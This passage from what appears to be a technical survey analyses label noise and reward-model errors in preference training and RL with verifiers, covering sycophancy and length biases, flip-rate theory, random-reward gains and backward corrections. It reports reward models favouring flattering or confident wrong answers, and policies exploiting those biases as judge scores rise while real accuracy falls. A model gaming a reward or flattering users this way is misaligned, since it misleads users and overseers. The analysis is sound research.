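With p = 0.80 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The gap shrinks to 1.05, but the short answer still scores higher. Flips that don't depend on content cannot reverse the expected ranking unless they affect more than half of the labels.

Now suppose some raters skim and mistake length for thoroughness, so 40% of the labels favouring the short answer flip and none of the others do. The short answer's share falls to 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the ranking reverses. These flips corrupt 32% of all labels instead of 10%, but random flips at 32% would leave the short answer ahead, so the higher rate does not explain the reversal.

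| What happens to the labels | Labels corrupted | Share for the short answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| 10% of all labels flip | 10% | 0.74 | +1.05 |
| 32% of all labels flip | 32% | 0.61 | +0.44 |
| 40% of labels for the short answer flip | 32% | 0.48 | −0.08 |

Collecting more labels does not help in the last row, since they would only estimate 0.48 more precisely.

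A reward model is trained on thousands of prompts at once. If raters tend to prefer longer answers on all of them, giving long answers a bonus lowers the training loss, and the model applies that bonus to prompts that no rater has seen. Randomly flipped labels do not favour any feature, so they do not create such a bonus, although a large model can memorise individual flips in a small dataset.

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when every label is correct. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every training pair, scoring answers by length fits the labels as well as scoring them by accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier theory to make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however many comparisons there are, so the data may not distinguish an irrelevant feature from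 a relevant one. Features such as length also carry some real information about quality, so a model that uses them often predicts the labels better than one that does not.

### Position is the only class

For a programmatic verifier, class-conditional noise (NAR) means that correct and wrong responses have different error rates, ρ₋ and ρ₊. For a comparison, the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better", not correct and wrong. Class-conditional noise would then mean that a rater errs more often when the better response is in one position, such as the second.

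If a rater's error rate depends on whether the better response comes first or second, randomly swapping the responses within each pair removes the difference. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that unequal error rates are equivalent to a single flip rate for any model that compares responses by the difference between their scores. In the paper's numerical example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. The rater never errs on those pairs but errs on half of the others, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. After random swaps, the better response comes first half of the time, and the error rate is 10% whether it comes first or second.

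Nishimori and colleagues illustrate unequal error rates with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to an older model's. Shuffling the responses equalises the error rates of the two positions here too, but all the errors still fall on pairs in which the older model wrote the better response. A reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style can learn to reward it. These errors are noise not at random (NNAR) regardless of presentation order, because they depend on a feature of the response.

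For preference pairs, the useful distinction is whether label flips depend on the content of the responses (NNAR) or not (NCAR). Class-conditional noise is meaningful when raters instead judge one response at a time, for example as acceptable or unacceptable.

A model in which the chance of a flipped label depends on the content of the responses can still leave out the direction of the flips. Xu and colleagues estimate each pair's flip probability from features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, such as their average length and the absolute difference between their lengths. Their estimate can rise when one answer is much longer, but it is the same whether the label favours the longer answer or the shorter one, so it cannot represent the skimming raters in the example.

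### Evidence on the labels

Researchers often argue that rating errors depend on the example being rated, but they have rarely measured this dependence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, reason that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, that tired annotators rate complex responses inconsistently, and that language models used as raters tend to favour long but factually wrong output. They write the error probability as a function ρ(x) of the text x and show that the expected training loss at x weights the loss on the true label by 1 − ρ(x) and the loss on wrong labels by ρ(x). Where ρ(x) is high, training mostly fits the errors, even if the dataset's average error rate is low.

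Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. These figures are uncertain as error rates because such tools compare each label with a trained model's prediction, so they can also flag honest minority opinions and cases that the model predicts badly. A rate close to one half, as in SHP, may reflect the predictor's errors as much as the raters'. Differences between datasets also do not show which instances within a dataset are more likely to be mislabeled. For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets with low rates as clean and added simulated label flips, so those experiments assume that errors depend on the instance and do not test it.

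*ResponseRank* (2025) provides limited direct evidence that annotators agree slightly less about longer texts, reporting a median correlation of −0.07 between length and consensus. The correlation is in the expected direction but tiny, and lower consensus may only mean that long responses are closer in quality.

Xu and colleagues simulated such flips, using a randomly initialised function of each pair's features to choose which labels to flip. They then trained models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, a one-billion-parameter model ranked 61.8% of clean test pairs correctly when 10% of the training labels were flipped, and 51.9%, hardly better than guessing, when 40% were. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 73.9% with 20% of labels flipped to 65.0% with 40%.

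Random label corruption gives a baseline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose raters rate the strength of each preference on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a fraction of the training labels with uniformly random ones and tested the models on clean benchmarks. Three of the seven possible labels would reverse any given preference, so replacing 75% of the labels reverses about 32% of them.

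| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 85.7% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 88.6% | 34.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 37.1% |

With a third of the preferences reversed, the same share as in the skimming example, the model still ranked 72.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly. This fits the arithmetic for random flips, which weaken the signal but don't reverse it.

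The last column reflects the fitted function more than the labels. RM-Bench's hard setting controls for style, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance there, a sign that they rely on stylistic cues. The model trained on the original labels did worse than chance, at 41.8%, and replacing a quarter of the labels made almost no difference. Random label noise evidently did not cause this error, although the original labels may be biased.

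Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves each corrupted label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label was moved. Despite its name, this noise has no preferred direction and does not depend on the content of a response, so the result gives no reason to expect robustness against raters who favour longer responses.

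### Disagreement without error

Some apparent label noise comes from differences in what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes annotators' mistakes from preference ambiguity, in which several outputs are valid for different users. One person wants a detailed answer that another finds too long, and a cautious answer may suit a safety-critical question but annoy someone in casual conversation.

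Labels alone cannot separate accidental errors from real differences in preference. A 60/40 split could come from raters who all prefer the brief answer but flip 40% of their labels by accident, or from a population in which 60% want brevity, 40% want detail and nobody makes a mistake. Asking the same raters again would help, because accidental flips change from one occasion to the next while a taste for detail persists. But a habit of mistaking length for thoroughness would also persist. Whether to call that habit an error depends on whether the true reward r* is supposed to represent what raters choose or what they would choose after reading carefully.

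If r* is the average preference of the population, the labels from the 40% minority are correct observations of it. A single score still has to rank one answer higher for everybody, so a policy trained on it tends to serve the majority. If r* is meant to depend on the user, the error comes from not giving the reward model the user's identity or instructions.

Honest disagreement can also produce a faulty reward function. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, reports that its developers often found pairs so ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context that trained annotators struggled to choose. When the developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. This is probably because opposing preferences about substance cancel out in training, while a weak shared preference for tidy formatting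 does not. The developers avoided some of this by writing down beforehand which preference each comparison was meant to express.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Measuring how a learned reward model scores a particular feature requires pairs of responses that differ in little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite responses to 100 questions so that the feature was exaggerated, then to rewrite the results back. Because both versions in a pair had been rewritten by the model, differences due to rewriting itself would largely cancel. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

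Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three general language models used as judges and four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. They report how often a model preferred the exaggerated version (skew) and how often it disagreed with the human majority (miscalibration). Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five features.

A reward model can strongly favor a feature without being wrong, because people may favor it too. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but most people also preferred it, and the models disagreed with the human verdict in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. Sycophancy shows why both the preference rate and the disagreement rate are needed. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, yet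 they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. The language-model judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the reward models' training comparisons. Annotators had chosen the list-like response in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one response had a list-like structure, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of those where only one used jargon. In the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

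The jargon result shows how a slight preference in the labels can become a consistent preference in the reward model. A preference share of 54.4% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. But a reward model that adds 0.18 for jargon will favor the jargon version every time the two responses are otherwise equal, because its scores are deterministic. Part of what Bharadwaj and colleagues call amplification may come from counting wins without regard to the size of the gap.

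The training comparisons do not fully explain the reward model's preference for jargon, since people liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than those comparisons would suggest. Annotators may have chosen the original jargon-heavy responses for other qualities, such as expertise, while the reward model learned to reward the vocabulary. In that case, the model learned the wrong preference even though many of the labels were right. With only 100 pairs per feature and all questions in English, the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

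The researchers also chose the five features themselves, and fixed lists of biases probably miss many others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates candidate explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them on altered responses. From only 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it found six recurring features that may be exploitable, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

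### Wrong answers with good manners

If a reward model prefers a wrong answer to a right one on a question with a known answer, it has made an error regardless of anyone's taste in style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models on such questions, mostly from tests of mathematics, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. Four of the models were recent and close to the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

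The sycophancy test used questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score. It added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model now favoured that answer. The model should agree with the user 0% of the time when the user is wrong and 100% of the time when the user is right.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
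|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ignorance cannot explain the errors in the middle column, because the selection includes only cases where the model ranked the correct answer first before the user suggested something else. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but are built on different language models. Their error rates range from 24% to 43%, so the preference data alone do not determine the size of the bias.

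All five reward models gave answers lower scores when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning. Every model scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although a sensible grader would do the opposite. Hedging only the correct answer reduced accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. They also appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and tested whether the level each model scored highest correlated with its accuracy on the question. The highest correlation was 0.35, and DeBERTa's was practically zero.

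Some reward models were biased toward long answers and others against them. For grade-school math problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it often chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several of the newer models preferred the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

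Two further biases have little to do with what a response says. Moving the correct option among positions A to D changed the models' accuracy by 2 to 28%. Rewards also varied with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance using the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the other nine. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some models. This is the pattern one would expect if the training data had rewarded a familiar style, as it would if an annotator always preferred GPT-4, but the correlation does not establish that cause.

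### Errors with a size and a sign

Like most verifier errors, the errors of learned reward models are deterministic and depend on the input (noisy not at random, or NNAR), so averaging repeated scores does not reduce them. Unlike verifier errors, they vary in size.

Let e = r̃ − r* be the error on a response, with both rewards on the same scale. A worse response b outscores a better response a when

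e(b) − e(a) > r*(a) − r*(b),

that is, when the difference in error exceeds the difference in quality. In the skimming example, the true gap was 1.39 and the fitted gap was −0.08, so the error favoured the long answer by 1.47. The same error would not change the ranking of two answers whose true gap was 3.

A single reward model's errors can vary widely in size. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model that misranked 433 RewardBench pairs by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.8 implies 98% confidence in the wrong response. A misranking by 0.1 lowers accuracy as much as one by 20, but a training algorithm responds to the size of the gap. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies, because RLHF usually weighs the score against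 a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A reward model can overvalue one feature of a response, such as confidence, while undervaluing another, such as length. A verifier's false positives and false negatives, by contrast, are errors in the verdict on a whole response. A feature that one reward model overvalues may also be undervalued by another, as happened with length.

Reward model errors differ from most verifier errors mainly in how many tasks they affect. A missing test or a wrong reference answer usually affects one task. A reward model computes every score with the same weights, so a bonus for confident wording can apply to questions about medicine, history and arithmetic. The size of the bonus may change with the prompt, but the policy does not have to rediscover it for each one. Ordinary responses from the same policy already differ in length, confidence and formatting,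 so a group of eight samples will usually contain some variation that the reward model can score wrongly.

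## How random reward flips affect training

Most of the errors described so far recur whenever the policy writes the same kind of response. Many experiments on noisy rewards use a simpler error, in which researchers grade each response correctly and then flip the reward with a fixed probability. These flips provide a useful baseline because the policy cannot learn to trigger them.

### From error rates to advantages

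A wrong response earns a reward of 1 with probability ρ₊, and a correct one does so with probability 1 − ρ₋, which equals ρ₊ + J. The expected reward is therefore E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₊ + J·r*.

Now take a group of responses to one prompt, of which a share a is correct. The group's average expected reward is ρ₊ + J·a. Subtracting it from the expected reward of response i gives

(ρ₊ + J·rᵢ*) − (ρ₊ + J·a) = J(rᵢ* − a).

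The constant ρ₊ cancels, and J multiplies what remains. If two of eight responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct ones +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. With J = 0.3, these values shrink on average to +0.225 and −0.075, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's noisy rewards. In a large group, the verifier accepts a share q = ρ₊ + J·a of the responses, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ. Unlike J alone, this ratio depends on which kind of error the verifier makes. The table gives the gap for a perfect verifier and for two noisy ones with J = 0.3.

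| Share of responses correct | Perfect verifier | ρ₊ = 0.7, ρ₋ = 0 | ρ₊ = 0, ρ₋ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.76 | 0.68 |

False positives add a lot of reward variation unrelated to correctness when most responses are wrong, and dividing by this variation weakens the training signal. False negatives have the same effect when most responses are correct.

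The difference between the two error types is smaller with small groups. At 10% accuracy, the verifier with false negatives accepts no answers in 78% of groups of eight, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. For groups of eight, the exact gaps are 0.60 with false positives and 0.76 with false negatives.

### Solutions in competition

Rad and colleagues use this gap to model a whole training run. They fix one prompt and sort the policy's possible responses into modes, which are recurring ways of tackling the problem. Each mode is either correct or wrong, and the policy picks mode i with probability pᵢ. Choosing a response is then like a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with different payouts.

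Each update changes a mode's logit, the number from which the policy computes the mode's probability. The expected change is proportional to

fᵢ = pᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā),

where Aᵢ is the mode's expected advantage and Ā is the average over all modes. The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns about a mode only when it samples it. Converting the logits back into probabilities gives

dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

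where η is the learning rate and f̄ is the average of the fᵢ, weighted by probability. Biologists call this a replicator equation and use it to describe natural selection: types with above-average fitness f spread, and the others decline.

Adding up the correct modes gives an equation for the policy's accuracy a on the prompt:

da/dt = η · (J/σ) · C · a²(1 − a)².

C is a positive number that depends on how concentrated the correct and wrong responses are in a few modes. When a is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, accuracy falls towards 0%. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually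 approaches.

This conclusion assumes that only the reward drives changes in the policy. Many training runs add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty, so noise that weakens the reward signal lowers final accuracy. Rad and colleagues also derive this result in their model.

The experiment to test the theory used Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Each response's verdict had an independent chance of being flipped. Every setting was run five times, and each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems, which were graded without noise.

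| J | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the policy improved or got worse. The model predicted the speed of change less well, since a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability while a J of +0.3 added only 2 to 3 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote more overlong responses, which the training software cut off and scored as 0. This would have added length-dependent false negatives and lowered J further. The noisy runs also finished with lower accuracy than the clean run, so the experiment supports the claim that noise slows learning but can't show that all the runs would eventually reach the same accuracy.

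### Flipping questions and flipping responses

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a policy could learn mathematics with 40% of its questions misgraded. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, reversing the rewards of all responses to each question selected for flipping. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, training failed.

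Lv and colleagues suggest that the policy tolerated the noise because wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. A simpler explanation is that J was still positive. Flipping 40% of rewards gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and J reaches 0 only when 50% are flipped. The low starting score also suggests that some of the gain came from learning to put the final answer where the checker looks for it.

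They flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual responses to slow learning without much affecting the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares both kinds of flip, and its results suggest the opposite. Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, with 16 responses per task and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The table shows the best validation reward reached with a 10% flip rate.

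| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All responses in a group together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Each response separately | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Separate flips reduce performance by 3 to 5 points, compared with less than 1 point for whole-group flips. Each result for separate flips comes from one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference appears in both models.

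Whole-group flips do less damage than separate flips because they never mix flipped and unflipped rewards within a group. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If a whole group flips with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean advantage. Separate flips have the same J, but they also scramble the ranking within the group.

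Suppose all 16 responses to an easy task are correct. If a single error flips all their rewards to 0, every advantage is zero and the error has no effect. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, at least one response is marked wrong in 81% of such groups, and GRPO penalises a correct program. These penalties fall at random and cancel on average, but they make each update noisier. They also become more common as the policy improves, because more groups are entirely correct.

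A policy that tolerates reward flips on 40% of questions may not tolerate them on 40% of individual responses. The taxonomy of label noise doesn't capture this distinction because it classifies errors by what they depend on, not by whether they occur together.

Whole-group flips also harm training when they are frequent enough. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with 20% flips, 0.870 with 30%, 0.806 with 40% and 0.355 with 50%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt the part of the reward that penalizes responses without a code block, so some of what the model learned under heavy noise may have been formatting.

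### When slower means worse

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation can make up for a noisy verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using every combination of six false-positive rates and six false-negative rates between 0 and 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. For the larger model, each doubling of the number of responses added about 3.4 points on average, but the gap between heavily corrupted and clean runs remained. They concluded that extra computation is no substitute for a better verifier.

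This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it seems. The theory predicts that more training steps will close the gap, whereas extra responses mainly make each step more precise. The runs also included a KL penalty, and the theory predicts a lower endpoint with that penalty. Extra responses did compensate in at least one case. With 30% flips of both kinds and 64 responses per prompt, the larger model beat the same model trained with a perfect verifier and 4 responses per prompt.

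In practice, however, slower learning often means a worse model, because developers have finite budgets and many use a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of noise-corrected GRPO in which independent flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The study used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty.

The policy's abilities before training also matter. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score fell to zero, although J was still 0.4. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated 40%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to pretraining data rather than to the model family itself. Further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen during reinforcement learning.

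Such collapses do not fit the replicator equation, which describes only the average update, not the randomness around it. A policy that seldom answers correctly gives training few correct responses to reinforce, so a run of unlucky updates may make it collapse before the signal accumulates. The task seems to matter too. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.643 on MBPP with 20% whole-group flips, close to its 0.658 with clean rewards.

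### False positives against false negatives

Researchers disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do, because at J = 0.3 the policy reached 14.6% with false positives and 16.0% with false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on how policies explore, reports a similar pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm and that a moderate rate of false positives may even help.

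The paper's own results give this conclusion little support. It reports one run per setting and fits a formula for final accuracy to each model's 108 runs. For the larger model, the formula predicts about the same gain, roughly 8 points, from a 30% rate of either error alone. For the smaller model, it predicts a loss of 6 points from 30% false positives and of 2 points from 30% false negatives.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but their design cannot settle the question because they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. False positives alone then give every response in the group full reward, and false negatives alone give every response zero, so the advantages vanish in both cases. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from tiny effects of the format penalty.

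The ratio J/σ may reconcile these results, because it implies that false positives should do more harm while most responses are wrong. Most responses were wrong throughout the experiment by Rad and colleagues. In the Mitsuhashi experiment, as predicted, false positives did more harm to the smaller model, whose fitted accuracy with a perfect verifier and eight responses was about 40%, compared with about 61% for the larger model. None of these studies was designed to vary the policy's accuracy, so this explanation is a conjecture.

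The same reasoning suggests that false negatives should become more harmful than false positives late in training. Rad and colleagues prove that, as accuracy nears 100%, the share of wrong responses at training time t shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the verifier makes false negatives and to 1/t² if it makes none. They cite this result to support their finding that false positives are worse, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

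### Random rewards that raised scores

If every reward is a coin flip, J is 0 and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Yet Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a contributor to the experiment, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 15.8 points, compared with 24.6 for correct rewards and 21.2 for rewarding only incorrect answers. Gupta and Joshi give later figures of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

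Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, often to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 90% can never rise that far, so the limit only restrains less likely tokens. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in code.

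Contamination is another possible explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that Qwen saw many of them in pretraining. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers argue that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect and that strong models from other families also improve. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

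A Qwen model's improvement under noisy rewards does not by itself show that it learned from the informative part of the reward. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to a peak of 70.21% on MATH-500 by rewarding phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers, though the score later fell as responses grew too long. This problem affects much of the evidence on noise tolerance, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

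A run with J = 0 on the same model and task can check whether a gain depends on the reward signal. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment, such a run gained 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips also failed to learn, so their result at 40% flips probably depends on the remaining signal, even though other rewards that carry no signal can raise Qwen's score.

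### A new coin toss each time

In all the flip experiments, the researchers flip rewards at random, with a new draw for each response or group that doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. Independent flips therefore average out. Suppose the flip rate is 40% and the policy writes one kind of wrong answer 100 times. That answer receives about 40 rewards, give or take 5, while a correct answer written as often receives about 60. After 1,000 attempts each, the totals are about 400 and 600, give or take 15, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to stay ahead for long.

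A real grader's errors depend on the response, and grading the same response again does not remove them. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, Qwen3 8B's best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, validation reward peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge had only one training run, and the judges differed in accuracy as well as in the structure of their errors, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of passing results, so a low false-negative rate was not enough to prevent the decline.

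## Corrections that rely on known flip rates

Random flips shrink the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses from 1 to J. A developer who knows the flip rates can rescale the rewards to restore the original gap. Statisticians devised this method for mislabeled training data, and researchers have since adapted it to preference labels and verifiers. Because the method corrects averages, its value depends on whether a grader's errors average out.

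### The backward correction

A verifier whose errors depend only on correctness gives a response an average reward of ρ₊ + J·r*. Solving for r* suggests replacing each observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₊) / J.

If ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, then J = 0.6. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for acceptance and −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17, for rejection. The verifier accepts 70% of correct responses, so their average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong responses, so their average is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. Researchers call this method the backward correction because it inverts the transition matrix. It requires both error rates.

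The correction makes individual rewards more variable. If ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.5, J is only 0.1, so an accepted response gets a reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. A correct response is equally likely to be accepted or rejected. Its average reward is still 1, but training needs many samples to average out the noise.

The correction shifts and scales all the rewards, and ordinary GRPO cancels this by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2026) describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the factor 1/J is kept. The other is to divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In the example above, if half of the responses to a prompt are correct, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67. Subtracting the 0.42 that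 comes from the flips leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards.

The second method is approximate because, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* points out, GRPO normalises each group's actual rewards separately, so rewards that are right on average can still produce biased advantages. In a small group, the estimated variance can also be negative, in which case El Mansouri and colleagues replace it with a small positive number.

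### Gains from the backward correction

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates while training two small models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. Without flips, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| ρ₊, ρ₋ | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
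| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction also helped in six further comparisons on harder mathematics problems, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the corrected Llama run scored about 5 points above the clean run at low noise, even though a correction can at best restore the clean update on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularises training, which helps a model generalise. Large differences between runs would also explain the gap.

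A real reward model's flip rates aren't known in advance, so El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them. They turned the scores of pretrained reward models into yes-or-no verdicts, set aside 20% of the training problems, and altered numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. They then counted the verdict errors on the correct and altered solutions. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Correcting with the measured rates added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K, across two policies and two reward models. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The measured rates may not carry over to training, because altered numbers are a different kind of mistake from those the policy makes.

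The paper also tests a version of GRPO that corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By the cancellation argument, this is the same algorithm as uncorrected GRPO, yet with one reward model it reached 72.8% and uncorrected GRPO reached 76.5%. The gap is more likely due to chance, which would mean that two runs of one algorithm can differ by almost 4 points, more than most of the gains with real reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary.

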